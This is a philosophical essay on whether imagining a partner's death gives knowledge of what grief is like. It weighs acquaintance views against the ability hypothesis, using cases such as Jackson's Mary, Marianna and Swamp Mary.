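# Imagining an experience and undergoing it: whether simulated grief shows what grief is like

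## What it means to know what a feeling is like

To know what an experience is like is to know how it feels to the person who has it, such as how coffee smells, how a migraine hurts, or how it feels to fall in love or lose a parent. Philosophers disagree about what this knowledge is and how people get it. Some think that only having the experience can provide it. Others think that people who have never had the experience can gain at least some of this knowledge by imagining it, as people often try to do when they face a decision or want to understand a friend in trouble. Grief after a death is a good test of the disagreement, because people can imagine the death of someone they love long before it happens.

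Suppose a woman whose partner is alive and well imagines the partner's death. She pictures the call from the hospital, the funeral, and the empty side of the bed. She weeps, and afterwards she concludes that she knows what bereavement is like. Whether she is right depends partly on what she means. She might mean that she has learned something about bereaved people, that she could now call up the feeling at will, or that she had the feeling itself for a few minutes. She might also have felt something else and mistaken it for grief.

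### How an experience feels

Thomas Nagel made the phrase "what it is like" standard in philosophy with *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He proposed that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, something it is like *for* the organism. Philosophers now usually speak of the phenomenal character of an experience, meaning how it feels to whoever has it. Nagel warned that the word "like" is misleading, since the question does not ask for a comparison. A widow may say that losing her husband was like losing a limb, and a woman who has only imagined such a loss can repeat the remark and agree with it. She has then learned what bereavement resembles without learning how it feels to the widow.

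Most bats find their way by sonar, a sense that humans lack. Nagel considered imagining that he had webbed arms, caught insects in his mouth at dusk and spent the day hanging upside down in an attic. He argued that this would show him, at best, what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, when he wanted to know what it is like for the bat. The woman could make the same mistake. When she pictures herself at the graveside or sorting through the clothes, she may be imagining only how her present self, with her partner asleep in the next room, would do what a widow does. Still, a widow is far closer to her than a bat is. Nagel himself thought that the distance between one subject and another falls on a continuum and that people understand even each other only partially, and he called the imagination "remarkably flexible". His example therefore shows one way in which her evening could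 have misled her, but not whether it did.

A second thought experiment, from Frank Jackson's *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), describes a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and broadcasts she has learned everything physical there is to know about the world, including what goes on in people who see colours. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it plain that she learns what it is like to see red. He used the case to attack the doctrine that everything is physical, but it is relevant here because it illustrates how someone can know a great deal about an experience and still not know how it feels. Yuri Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) notes that Mary need not be omniscient. The philosopher L.A. Paul's "ordinary Mary", who knows about as much of brains and colours as anyone else, will usually do just as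 well. A psychologist who had read every study of bereavement but never lost anybody would be in roughly Mary's position, although the psychologist would presumably have felt sadness, fear and longing, whereas Mary has seen no colours at all.

Readers of the case often miss Jackson's clarification that Mary, while in the room, would not *know* what seeing red is like, whatever her powers of imagination. He never said that she could not *imagine* it. Whether the woman managed to imagine grief is therefore a separate question from whether doing so gave her any knowledge of how it feels.

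A person can also have a feeling without knowing when other people have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry describes a variant of Mary's story by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. Marianna also grows up without colour. She then sees red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no pictures of the sky. When she looks at four coloured slides, she has all four colour experiences but cannot tell which one other people have when they look at a clear daytime sky. She may well guess the red one. The woman could be in the same position after her tears. She certainly felt something, and she may be able to recognise it if it comes back, but she cannot find out whether bereaved people feel it by attending harder to the feeling.

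### Knowing truths, knowing how, and knowing a thing

Textbooks commonly divide knowledge into three kinds. Cath starts from this division but notes that philosophers can challenge it. A person can know *that* something is so, as a widow knows that she slept badly for a year. She can know *how* to do something, which many philosophers, following Gilbert Ryle, equate with having an ability. She can also know a thing, a person or a place. Bertrand Russell held that some knowledge of things is acquaintance, a direct awareness of the thing that does not reduce to knowing truths about it. It is not obvious which kind of knowledge the woman is claiming, and ordinary English does not settle the question.

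Daniel Stoljar, in *The Knowledge Argument and Two Interpretations of ‘Knowing what it’s like’*, traces part of the difficulty to an ambiguity in the clause that follows "knows", which can either pose a question or name a thing. Suppose a conference is in Rio. "Alice knows where the conference is" can mean that she knows a fact that answers the question "Where is the conference?", or that she knows Rio itself. Other verbs favour one reading. "Alice *wonders* where the conference is" means that she has a question in mind, while "Alice *loves* where the conference is" most naturally means that she loves the city. "She knows what bereavement is like" has the same two readings. It can mean that she knows an answer to the question of what bereavement is like, or that she knows the experience.

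If the woman only needs to know an answer, her conclusion seems too easily true. Stoljar observes that Mary, still in her room, already knows that seeing red is more like seeing grey than it is like playing the piano. The woman likewise knew before she sat down that bereavement hurts, and that it hurts more than losing an umbrella, but nobody would say that she therefore knew what it was like. Better answers do not obviously solve the problem. Cath imagines someone who reads an astronaut's full and accurate account of walking on the moon and thinks, truly, "so *that* is the way it feels", meaning the feeling described in the book. The reader knows a truth about the feeling but still cannot bring it to mind. If the woman instead claims to know the experience itself, she seems to need some sort of contact with it, just as we would hesitate to say that someone who has only read the guidebook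 knows Rio.

It also matters whose feeling she is asking about. Stoljar (2016) argues in *The Semantics of ‘What it’s like’ and the Nature of Consciousness* that sentences about what something is like describe how an event affects somebody. The person affected is usually the one who takes part in the event, but Cath points out that it can be someone else, as when a father says what it is like for him that his son has learned to ride a bicycle. A partner's death is such a case, since one person dies and another is left to feel it. The woman may want to know how this death would affect *her*, or how such deaths affect people generally. Widows can tell her a good deal about people generally, but they can give only indirect evidence about her own case, which is probably the one she cares about most.

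### The experience condition and the answer condition

Cath organises the subject around two claims, each plausible on its own. The *experience condition* is that one knows what an experience is like only if one has had it. Mary's story supports it, as does the everyday remark that you don't know until it happens to you. The *answer condition* is that one knows what an experience is like only if one knows an answer to the question of what it is like. Grammar supports this condition, because knowing where the shop is, or when the play starts, is knowing an answer to a question, and knowing what something is like appears to be the same kind of knowledge.

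The two claims are compatible, because each states only a requirement for the knowledge, and it could have both requirements. But they suggest different views of what the knowledge is. An answer to a question is a truth, and people can generally know truths about things they have never had. Cath can know that houses are overpriced without ever having owned an overpriced one. People can also tell each other truths. If Sarah knows that the play starts at eight and tells Sam, then Sam knows it too. If knowing what an experience is like were simply knowing a truth, a widow could tell someone what grief is like, and the woman's evening of imagining would have been unnecessary. If the experience condition holds, neither conversation nor imagining can provide this knowledge. Anyone who accepts both claims has to explain why people who haven't had an experience can't know this one sort of truth about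 it.

The ambiguity Stoljar identifies suggests that the experience condition and the answer condition may not conflict, because the first may be true of knowing the experience and the second of knowing an answer. Cath rejects this reply, and I think his objection is persuasive enough that the later debate has to start from it.

When Mary sees red for the first time, she might well say that she had always wondered what it was like, and now she knows. To wonder is to have a question in mind, so part of what she has gained is an answer she lacked until she had the experience. A widower could naturally say the same about grief in the weeks after the funeral. The experience condition therefore applies to some extent on both readings, and the tension remains.

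On a strict reading of the experience condition, the woman does not know what grief is like, because her partner is alive. The answer condition leaves her case open, because she has some answers but having an answer may not be enough for knowing.

### Bereavement, grief and mourning

Which experience she would need to have had depends on what "grief" means, and psychologists use the relevant words more narrowly than most people do. Boerner, Stroebe and colleagues (2015), in *Theories of Grief and Bereavement*, define bereavement as the objective situation of a person who has experienced the death of someone significant, and grief as the emotional experience of the reactions that may follow. The entry *Grief and Bereavement* reserves "mourning" for actions that express grief and are shaped by social and cultural custom. According to Philosophy Break's summary of his work, the philosopher Michael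 Cholbi holds that mourning need not express grief, because people can take part in rituals for the dead without grieving.

In *Grief over Non-Death Losses*, Ratcliffe and Richardson point out that people also speak of grief over illness, unemployment, the end of a relationship or the loss of a treasured possession. They argue that these experiences share a structure with grief over a death.

Strictly, then, bereavement is a situation and has no feel of its own, so asking what it is like means asking what it is like to grieve over a death. Nothing the woman does in her armchair can make her bereaved. But suppose she grieved over a divorce ten years ago. She has then experienced grief, though not over a death, and whether she meets the experience condition depends on how finely one sorts experiences into kinds. Grief also includes many different feelings, so one evening could match only part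 of it.

### What the woman did that evening

"Imagining the death" can mean four things, and she may have done all of them. She can *suppose* that her partner is dead, as she might when working out whether she could pay the mortgage alone, which takes no imagery or feeling. She can *imagine the scene*, with the ringing telephone and the coffin, which a person can do without much emotion. She can *imagine the feeling*, by bringing a likeness of grief to mind. And she can *actually feel something* because of what she imagines, as her tears suggest she did.

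Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, draws on a related distinction between propositional imagining, which resembles belief or judgement, and experiential imagining, which involves imagery or felt qualities. He explains imagining a feeling as a kind of simulation. The imagining has some of the phenomenal character of the experience it represents, and the more of that character it shares, the more accurate it is. His example of failure is Eric, an American whose Australian friends have misinformed him about vegemite, a salty spread. Eric imagines a sweet taste with a hint of liquorice, and however vividly he imagines it, he has not brought the taste of vegemite to mind.

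Amy Kind, in *Mary's Powers of Imagination*, would say that Eric did imagine eating vegemite. A pregnant woman who pictures her baby with less hair than he turns out to have is still picturing him, but getting him slightly wrong. By the same reasoning, the woman in the armchair did imagine grief, even if she imagined it badly. Kind suggests that when people say they "can't imagine" what the parents of a murdered child are going through, they are often expressing horror or are unwilling to try. Sometimes they mean that they doubt they could imagine it *correctly*, and the woman ought to have the same doubt about her own conclusion.

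In introspective simulation, a person imagines herself in a situation and attends to the resulting feelings to learn what the real feelings would be like. The method can teach her this only so far as the two sets of feelings are alike. If she cries while imagining the death of someone she loves, her tears come from a real feeling, but they do little to show that the feeling resembles grief. It may be dread of a loss still to come, or tenderness towards someone in the next room, and neither need be much like grief over a person who has died.

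### The main positions

Earl Conee defends the acquaintance view, which says that knowing what grief is like means having it and noticing it. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow's ability hypothesis says that this knowledge consists of abilities, which for Lewis are the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise the experience. Kind argues in The Philosophers' Magazine that imagination is a skill, and that people who are good at it can use familiar experiences to imagine ones they have never had. Cath holds that this knowledge comes in degrees, so someone who has not had an experience may still know in part what it is like.

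## The view that a feeling is known only by having it

If knowing what grief is like is a matter of acquaintance, the woman in the armchair needs to have the feeling, not more information about widows. Philosophers who take this view disagree about whether she must also think something true about the feeling, and whether the knowledge outlasts it. Depending on their answers, she may have known what grief was like for as long as she was crying, or never known it.

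### From Russell to Conee

Russell explained his idea of acquaintance in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of his 1912 book, using the colour of his table as an example. Saying that it was brown, or rather dark, would add truths about the colour, but would not make him know the colour itself any better, because he already knew it "perfectly and completely" when he saw it.

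Russell thought that people are also acquainted with what goes on in their own minds, such as a pain or a desire for food, and that memory acquaints them with what they felt in the past. They know the contents of other people's minds only by description, as when the woman thinks of "the feeling my neighbour has had since her husband died". She can pick out her neighbour's feeling this way, and learn truths about it, without being directly aware of it. Russell did not list imagination as a separate source of acquaintance. But whatever she feels while she pictures the funeral is in her own mind, so she can be acquainted with it by introspection.

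According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, acquaintance, unlike belief, involves no judgement and needs a real object, just as nobody can kick a ball that does not exist. The woman therefore cannot be acquainted with grief by mistake, but she can be acquainted with some other feeling and wrongly judge that it is grief. The entry illustrates this kind of awareness with a person in pain who becomes absorbed in a conversation and for a while does not notice the pain. If the pain continued, the person's acquaintance with it lapsed during the conversation and resumed afterwards.

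Conee gave his account in "Phenomenal Knowledge" (1994), a reply to Jackson's story about Mary. As Cath explains it, having an experience and noticing it is enough to know what it is like, without any facts or further abilities. Conee held that even a Mary without any visual imagination would know what red is like while she looked at a tomato. When Mary leaves her room and exclaims "Aha!", she has discovered a quality, not a fact. On Conee's account, the experience condition is true and the answer condition is false. The account also implies that a new widow too busy with the undertaker to notice her feelings does not yet know what grief is like, but will know once she notices her grief.

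### Where later versions disagree

Pitt gives the purest version of this view in *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts*. He holds that knowing what an experience is like just is having it, although he allows that it may take some attention. It requires no thought and no concepts, so a diner can know what uni (sea urchin) tastes like without knowing that she is eating it. The knowledge lasts only as long as the quality is present, and Pitt accepts that nobody literally knows what red looks like unless they are seeing or imagining it. What people keep is the capacity to know, which is no more knowledge than the capacity to whistle is whistling. It follows that a widow who is laughing at a film does not, at that moment, know what grief is like. Most people would say that she does, and Pitt grants that we talk this way, just as we call someone a good whistler while he is asleep, but he denies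 that it is literally true.

In *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*, Gertler instead holds that acquaintance gives a person a new way of *thinking* about a quality. Before her release, Mary can think of the look of red as the quality that ordinary people experience when light of 620 to 780 nanometres strikes their retinas. She can think of it in terms of what it is like only when it occurs in her own experience. In *Renewed Acquaintance* (2012), Gertler argues that in some judgements of this kind the quality itself overlaps with the person's grasp of it. Gertler's example is a gentle pinch, which readers can try on themselves while attending to how it feels. The woman can think of grief as "what widows feel", but by Gertler's standard she knows what it is like only if the same quality has occurred in her own experience.

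Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, deny that acquaintance is enough to know what an experience is like. Their Mary wears contact lenses that show her only black and white. The lenses dissolve, and she wakes in a room that she painted herself, believing she knows which colour went on which wall. If the labels on the paint tins were wrong, she might look at a green wall and think "so this is red". She would be acquainted with green but would not know what it is like to see red. Nor would she know it if she looked at a red wall and formed no thought at all. Mary needs a true answer to the question of what seeing red is like, and her reason for believing it has to be her own acquaintance with red.

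Grzankowski and Tye, unlike Pitt, think that acquaintance can outlast the experience. Grzankowski had recently tasted Marmite for the first time, having wrongly expected something salty and beefy. He says he still knows the taste because he can recall it, imagine it and, he is confident, identify it. Someone who can no longer do any of this with a favourite childhood sweet has lost her acquaintance with its taste, even if she remembers that she liked it. Grzankowski and Tye's view is more believable in the case of the widow at the film. It implies that she still knows what grief is like, because she could bring it back to mind.

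There is also disagreement about concepts. Gertler holds that acquaintance makes a new way of thinking possible, but Pitt, Grzankowski and Tye disagree. Pitt argues that thinking is a distinct kind of experience, so a colour can no more be part of a thought than a smell can be part of a sound. Grzankowski and Tye point out how easily people pick up concepts from each other. In an example from Tyler Burge, a patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh will normally accept his doctor's correction that arthritis affects only the joints. This suggests that he shared the doctor's concept all along, although he understood it badly. If concepts are this easy to share, the woman can think every thought about grief that a widow can, but she lacks the feeling, or a belief that rests on it.

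### Does imagining grief count as having it?

Suppose that the very quality of grief arose in the woman as she imagined the funeral. Then she has had the feeling. Pitt accepts the equivalent claim about colours. He imagines a Mary who has never seen puce but, through some neurological fluke, can visualise it. As soon as she does, she knows what puce looks like. By the same reasoning, the woman would know what grief is like without anyone having died. This is consistent with the acquaintance view, and arguably with the experience condition too, since she would have had the experience. But it much weakens the claim that you don't know until it happens to you, because only the feeling has to happen, and a death is just its usual cause.

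Suppose that her imagining only *represented* grief, roughly as a map represents a hill without being steep. Then the quality did not occur in her, however detailed the representation was, so she is not acquainted with it. She may know a good deal about grief by description, but she does not meet Gertler's requirement.

An acquaintance theorist can therefore always deny that someone came to know a feeling by imagining it instead of having it. Imagining that produces the feeling's quality counts as having the feeling, and any other imagining gives no acquaintance with it. This makes the view very hard to refute with examples of successful imagining. It also makes the view less informative about the woman than it first appears, because applying it to her requires finding out whether imagined grief has the same quality as felt grief, which the concept of acquaintance cannot settle.

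If grief is a simple quality, an acquaintance theorist should say that someone who imagines it and feels something similar but fainter is still not acquainted with grief. In the same way, someone who has seen pink but never red is acquainted only with pink, even though the two colours resemble each other.

This reply is less convincing for anything complex. Grzankowski and Tye observe that one whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell, but that nobody gets to know London by flying over it, or even by sitting in Trafalgar Square for a month. They consider the suggestion that knowing a complex thing requires acquaintance with many of its parts. Grief is surely more like London than the smell of skunk. The woman might have experienced one quality that occurs in grief, perhaps a sudden sense of absence, and still be far from knowing grief.

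What she can imagine may also depend on her past. In a 1958 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Herbert Feigl held that a Martian who lacked our kinds of experience would also lack the kind of imagery and empathy that depends on direct acquaintance with their qualities. If Feigl was right, a woman who buried her father ten years ago may be able to bring back some of what she felt, but a woman who has never grieved has no such feeling to bring back. Pitt's fluke doesn't count against this, because it shows only that imagining an unfamiliar quality is conceivable, not that people can do it.

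If the woman's tears came from dread or plain sadness, she was acquainted with that feeling and not with grief. By Conee's or Pitt's standard, she knew what that feeling was like. But if she thought "so this is grief", she was like Mary with the wrong labels on her paint tins. If she had thought "so this is how it feels to dread losing someone", she could also have gained knowledge by Grzankowski and Tye's standard, though not the knowledge she wanted.

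### Feeling something without knowing what it is

Nida-Rümelin's story of Marianna, who sees colours before she learns which is which, separates having a quality from knowing what it is a quality of. *What Mary Couldn't Know*, which contains the original version, explains why Marianna picks the wrong slide. People have told her how beautiful the sky is on a summer's day. She finds the red slide especially beautiful, so after some reflection she points to it and says she believes the sky looks like that. She still believes that the sky looks blue to other people, because she trusts those who told her so.

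Marianna thus seems to believe both that the sky looks blue to people and that it looks red to them. Nida-Rümelin removes the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Marianna has a *nonphenomenal* belief that the sky looks blue, which she acquired by learning to use the word as other people do. She also has a *phenomenal* belief that it looks red, which is about a quality she has experienced herself. In ordinary life the two kinds of belief almost always agree, so nobody needs to distinguish them.

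Nida-Rümelin uses the case to divide what Mary learns into two steps. Seeing the colours allows Marianna to ask which of these four qualities other people experience when they look at the sky, a question she could not have considered before. She can weigh the possibilities and even assign them probabilities. She finds the answer only later, when she goes outside and is surprised by what she sees. Between the two steps she can answer the question wrongly, a mistake she could not have made before she had seen any colour.

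Suppose that during the evening the woman felt dread, tenderness and a sort of longing. Like Marianna, she can now ask which of these, if any, other people feel in the situation she has in mind. She may correctly say that widows feel grief but mistake her dread for grief, and her words would not reveal the mistake. Someone could correct Marianna by pointing to a blue object and telling her that people call this "blue", but nobody can point to a feeling in that way. A widow can only describe when her grief comes, what sets it off and what it makes her want to do, and the woman must then judge whether anything she felt matches.

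A person can also grieve without recognising it. Imagine a man whose brother has died and who is irritable and listless for months. He blames overwork, but his mood is in fact grief. He has the feeling and notices it. On Conee's account he knows what grief is like, and Pitt would agree that he knows this at least while the mood lasts. Pitt mentions Marianna to make this point about colours, saying that if Mary first saw puce in a room without identifiable objects, she would know what puce looks like without knowing that it was puce.

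Grzankowski and Tye would presumably say that the man does not know what grief is like, since he has no belief about his mood that he could offer as an answer. If a friend then tells him that he is grieving, he learns that what he has been feeling is what other people feel when someone dies. This is more than learning a new use for a word, just as Marianna learns more than vocabulary when she finally sees the sky.

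Pitt can reasonably say that the man had some knowledge of his feeling before the friend spoke. But the woman in the armchair wanted to know what bereavement is like, and she has not learned that if she is only familiar with a feeling that may or may not occur in bereavement. Grzankowski and Tye's stricter account fits her question better.

### The objection that this is knowledge of truths

Pitt reports that Michael Tye had earlier argued, against views like Conee's, that being acquainted with a quality cannot be the same as knowing what an experience is like. Samantha knows the colour red, and red is my favourite colour, but it does not follow that she knows what my favourite colour is. Similarly, the grieving man knows a certain feeling, and that feeling is what grief is like, but it does not follow that he knows what grief is like, because that requires knowing a truth.

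Pitt replies that the word "know" changes its meaning halfway through the argument. Samantha is *acquainted* with red. If the conclusion is also about acquaintance, it follows, because red is my favourite colour and she is acquainted with it. But it does not follow that she knows that red is my favourite.

Conee could defend himself in a similar way with Stoljar's distinction between knowing an answer and knowing the experience itself. As Cath explains, Conee could say that his account is only about knowing the experience, so arguments about answers to questions do not affect it. He could add that Mary already had the answers, since while still in her room she could point to someone looking attentively at a rose and think, truly, that red things look *that* way.

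Besides his point that Mary had *wondered* what red was like, Cath has a second objection to this defence, which he takes from Tye. When Mary points at another person and thinks "that is what seeing red is like", her state of knowledge seems very different from when she thinks it about her own experience, even though she knows a truth in both cases. The woman could have pointed to a weeping widow at any time and thought "grief feels like *that*". She would have been right, but the thought would have given her nothing that she hoped to get from her evening of imagining.

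On Grzankowski and Tye's account, whether someone who holds a belief about an experience knows what it is like depends on how they came to hold that belief. In their example, Mary sees red while a machine records her brain activity, and she thinks "this experience is amazing". Someone then fits her with new lenses and erases her memory of the episode. Later she watches a video of herself, which she takes to be a live video of a friend. The person on the screen calls the experience amazing, and Mary repeats the words. She has the same belief about the same experience as before, but now she holds it on somebody's word, and she no longer knows what seeing red is like.

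Grzankowski and Tye's claim that knowing what a feeling is like depends on where the knowledge came from might look like a special rule invented to save their theory. Anyone who knows that Jerry ate the cake knows who ate it, however she found out. They answer that knowing *how* to do something can also depend on where the knowledge came from. In an example they borrow from Berit Brogaard, a scholar called Tim has read a great deal about skiing, including that beginners slow down by bringing the tips of their skis together, but he doesn't know how to ski until he has spent ten days on the slopes with an instructor.

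They also allow a looser standard in some conversations. If a nervous volunteer in a colour experiment fears that red will be like a terrifying hallucination, Mary can tell him that it is a lot like orange, and there she counts as knowing what red is like. In this looser sense, a counsellor who has never lost anyone may know what bereavement is like. The woman wanted to meet the stricter standard, by which her evening succeeded only if she both felt the quality of grief and formed a true belief because of it.

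### Knowledge without the experience

Some philosophers think that a person could know what an experience is like without having had it. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, Alter draws on a case Peter Unger described in 1966, in which scientists build a cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who learned what red looks like by seeing it. The duplicate has never seen red, but he plausibly knows what seeing it is like.

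Alter adds the case of Swamp Mary, which he takes from Daniel Dennett, who credits it to Gabriel Love. Just before Mary is due to leave her room, lightning rearranges her brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have left it in, without making her hallucinate a rose. Alter points out that he knows what red is like even when he is neither seeing nor imagining it. His state then closely resembles Swamp Mary's, so it seems reasonable to say that she knows it too. He calls her knowledge "unearned". He notes that Jackson made a similar point in 1998, when he wrote that false memory traces would be enough.

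Applied to grief, the argument implies that an exact duplicate of a widow, created five minutes ago, would know what it is like to grieve for a husband even though she had never had one.

Pitt can reject the argument at its first step. In his view, Alter does not know what red is like when he is neither seeing nor imagining it, so neither does Swamp Mary. Both have the capacity to know, and will know as soon as they imagine red. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the claim that made Pitt's account hard to believe in the case of the widow at the film.

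Grzankowski and Tye have more difficulty, because they agree with Alter that people still know what an experience is like after it ends. They say that the abilities to recall, imagine and identify a quality sustain acquaintance with it, but Swamp Mary has never had acquaintance to sustain. They could insist that she does not know what red is like until she first imagines it. But then two people whose brains are in relevantly similar states would differ in what they know only because one of them had once looked at a rose. That difference is defensible, since whether a belief counts as knowledge often depends on how the person acquired it. Still, the missing experience looks less important, because Swamp Mary could imagine and recognise red as well as anyone.

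Alter also argues that such knowledge can survive the loss of the abilities. In his example, John has seen red but no other colour, and a brain injury leaves him unable to imagine, recognise or remember red. He later recovers these abilities without seeing red again. Alter asks why John should recover them for red and not for green unless the knowledge was there all along. Grzankowski and Tye would have to say that John lost his acquaintance with red and then regained it. Alter concedes that whether to call states like John's and Swamp Mary's "knowledge" may be partly a matter of terminology.

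An acquaintance theorist can also keep the main idea in a weaker form. Following David Chalmers, Alter distinguishes two sorts of concept. People form a *direct* concept of a quality by attending to it, and that concept lasts only as long as the experience. A *standing* concept persists afterwards. Swamp Mary has a standing concept of the look of red but no direct one. The theorist can therefore still hold that direct awareness of a quality requires the quality to be present, and give up only the claim that all later knowledge of it must come from an actual experience.

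Alter's cases count against the experience condition as a strict requirement, but much less against it as a claim about how people in fact learn. People ordinarily acquire a widow's memories by being widowed, and lightning won't actually give them to the woman. According to Alter, Unger himself noted that the early empiricists, who said similar things, may have meant only the claim about how people learn.

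The cases still bear on hers, because if what matters is the state grief leaves behind, and not the death that usually causes it, imagining might in principle produce that state too. Alter suggests, in the spirit of Hume's missing shade of blue, that someone who had seen red, white and blue separately might work out what an American flag looks like from a detailed description. An acquaintance theorist can accept this, because the person has already seen every colour in the flag. If grief consists of feelings the woman already knows, such as longing, fear and disbelief, she might be able to put it together in the same way. If it includes a quality she has never felt, the acquaintance theorist will say that neither a widow's description nor any combination of familiar feelings can acquaint her with it.

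## The view that knowing a feeling is being able to imagine it

On the ability hypothesis, the woman can know what grief is like without ever having felt it. She knows if she can do certain things, such as call the feeling to mind when she chooses or recognise it if it comes. A widow laughing at a film still knows what grief is like, because she keeps these abilities while she is not using them.

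### Lewis's three abilities and Nemirow's one

Laurence Nemirow proposed the idea in a 1979 dissertation and a 1980 book review. He held that knowing what an experience is like is a single ability, the ability to imagine having it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, credited Nemirow and gave a longer list of abilities.

Lewis was answering an opponent who reasons as Jackson did about Mary. The opponent says that someone who has never tasted vegemite does not know what it is like, and that no amount of physics or physiology will teach him. The opponent concludes that tasting it must give him a special kind of information that science leaves out. Lewis agreed that lessons would not help, but denied that the taster gains any information. By "information" he meant something that rules out possibilities that were open before, and he held that tasting vegemite rules out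 none. He thought the taster instead becomes able to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict his own behaviour by imaginative experiment, for instance whether he would eat a second helping of vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

Lewis illustrated the idea with an imaginary machine that combines two devices. One is a data bank, which stores what people tell it and reasons from it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to and compares later patterns with the template. If someone gives the machine a full description of an unfamiliar pattern, it can answer questions about the pattern, but it can't make a template from the description. When it is exposed to the pattern itself, it makes the template and gains an ability but no information. Lewis thought that people "might be rather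 like that". If they are, a widow can describe her first year to the woman in complete detail and still not enable her to imagine it.

In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz complains that almost everyone who writes about the hypothesis takes it to exclude any knowledge of truths, and points out that Lewis used "information" in a special sense. Under Lewis's 1983 definition of the word, he could allow that the taster comes to know a truth, as long as that truth rules out nothing that was previously possible.

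Lewis called experience "the best teacher", and even the only practical one, but he did not think it was the only possible one. As Cath explains, Lewis reasoned that a new experience changes a person's physical state, and that magic or future neurosurgery might make the same change in someone who had never had the experience. That person would then know what the experience was like. In Lewis's view, experience matters because it produces the abilities, and anything else that produced them would give the same knowledge.

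If the woman can imagine grief accurately, then on Nemirow's version of the view she already knows what it is like, even though her partner is alive. Anyone who denies that she knows has to argue that she could not have acquired this ability just by picturing a funeral. Whether she could is largely a question about what human imagination can do, and the definition of knowledge does not settle it.

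She cannot remember a grief she never had, and remembering is on Lewis's longer list of abilities. But Lewis cannot consistently treat remembering as essential. He said that someone who gained the abilities through neurosurgery would know what the experience was like, and Cath points out that this person could only seem to remember it.

### Why the imagining has to be accurate

Eric, the misinformed American, can imagine his sweet version of vegemite. If any ability to imagine eating vegemite were enough, he would know what eating it is like. Cath concludes that the hypothesis must require an ability to imagine the experience *accurately*. Nanay (2009) makes the same point about bats in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*. Someone with a wild enough imagination can imagine being a bat, but may get it completely wrong.

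Accurately imagining *that* something is so is not enough either. Cath's example is goody gumdrops, an ice cream sold in New Zealand. People who have never tried it can correctly imagine that it tastes partly like ice cream and partly like bubble gum, while those who have tried it can usually bring the taste itself back to mind. Similarly, the woman could correctly imagine that she would sleep badly and dread the weekends, without bringing any likeness of grief to mind.

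Even a good imagining lacks some of the felt qualities of the real experience. Cath notes that imagining a foul medicine is never as bad as swallowing it. An ability theorist therefore has to say how accurately someone must be able to imagine a feeling to count as knowing it. This is hard for a taste and harder for grief, which has many parts that a person could get right or wrong separately.

Eric also cannot tell that he is wrong, and he can be as sure of his imagined taste as an Australian is of the real one. The philosopher D. H. Mellor, whom Nanay quotes, suggested that people imagine an experience correctly when they imagine it in a way that makes them recognise it once they have it. Eric would fail this test at his first bite. The woman cannot take it until her partner dies. If she then recognised the feeling, that would show she had known what grief was like since her evening in the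 armchair, although nobody, including her, could have confirmed it before.

Nanay objects to tests of this kind, and to Lewis's list, because some people who lose their sight late in life can still visualise red but can no longer recognise it. They say they know what it is like to see red, and there is no reason to doubt them. A defender could reply that they *would* recognise red if they saw it. Nanay answers that in this generous sense of ability, everyone can travel at the speed of light, and Mary could already recognise red in her room. But lacking a skill is different from lacking the opportunity to use it, as someone who has never had a piano lesson is different from a pianist without a piano. Mary is more like the person who has never had a lesson. The woman would be like the pianist if she could imagine grief accurately, since she would lack only a grief to recognise.

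### Conee's objections

Conee describes a version of Mary who cannot visualise colours, and argues that she still knows what red is like while she looks at a tomato. If he is right, knowing what an experience is like does not require the ability to imagine it. The objection is at least as persuasive about grief. Suppose a man whose wife died last week has never been able to call up a feeling at will. It would be strange to tell him that he does not know what grief is like.

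Nanay doubts that people like Conee's Mary exist. P. F. Strawson argued that perceiving always involves imagination, and the best-known cases of patients who supposedly see without being able to visualise are inconclusive, because some of these patients may still visualise involuntarily. This is a weak defence, because the hypothesis is about what the knowledge *is* and should not depend on whether such patients exist. Nanay disagrees, and takes the hypothesis to be only about actual human beings.

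Nemirow's side has a better answer to a related objection by Michael Tye. Mary looks at a rose of a shade Tye calls red17. She cannot remember so fine a shade, so next week she will be unable to tell it from red15 or red19. Yet she surely knows what it is like to see red17 while she is looking at it. Nanay, citing Nemirow, replies that while the rose is in front of her, she can distinguish it from a sample of red15 held beside it. A week later she has lost that ability, but by then she has also stopped knowing what red17 is like. Coleman, in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, likewise thinks it plausible that Mary has Lewis's abilities while she sees the colour, even if she loses them immediately afterwards.

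This deals with the case of Tye's Mary, who forgets a shade, but not with that of Conee's Mary, who by stipulation cannot imagine red even while looking at it. A defender of the view must either deny that Conee's Mary is possible or give up the claim that imagining is necessary.

Conee also argued that the ability to imagine an experience is not *sufficient* for knowing what it is like. In his example, Martha has seen burgundy and fire engine red but never cherry red, and she is very good at visualising shades that lie between two others. Once someone tells her that cherry red lies between those two, she can imagine it, but Conee says she does not know what it looks like until she actually imagines it.

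The woman may have been in Martha's position before she sat down in the armchair. Perhaps she could have combined familiar feelings into an accurate likeness of grief, but if she had never tried, it would be odd to say she already knew what grief was like.

One reply is that Martha has only the ability to acquire the ability to imagine cherry red. Nanay compares her to someone who speaks no Swahili but could learn it by taking a course. Paul Raymont had argued that Martha has nothing to learn first, because when she works out the shade between the two reds, she is already imagining cherry red. If Raymont is right, she had the ability to imagine it all along, and Conee's objection to Nemirow's version stands.

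### Nanay's revision

Nanay concludes that the hypothesis picks out the wrong ability. On the revised account, a person knows what an experience is like if she can tell having or imagining it apart from having or imagining any other. Being able to do this with either real or imagined experiences is enough. The late-blind therefore know what seeing red is like, because they can tell imagined red from imagined blue. Conee's Mary does too, because she can tell a red tomato from a green one. Martha does not yet know what seeing cherry red is like, since she would have to do a good deal of comparing before she could tell it from a shade such as rubine red.

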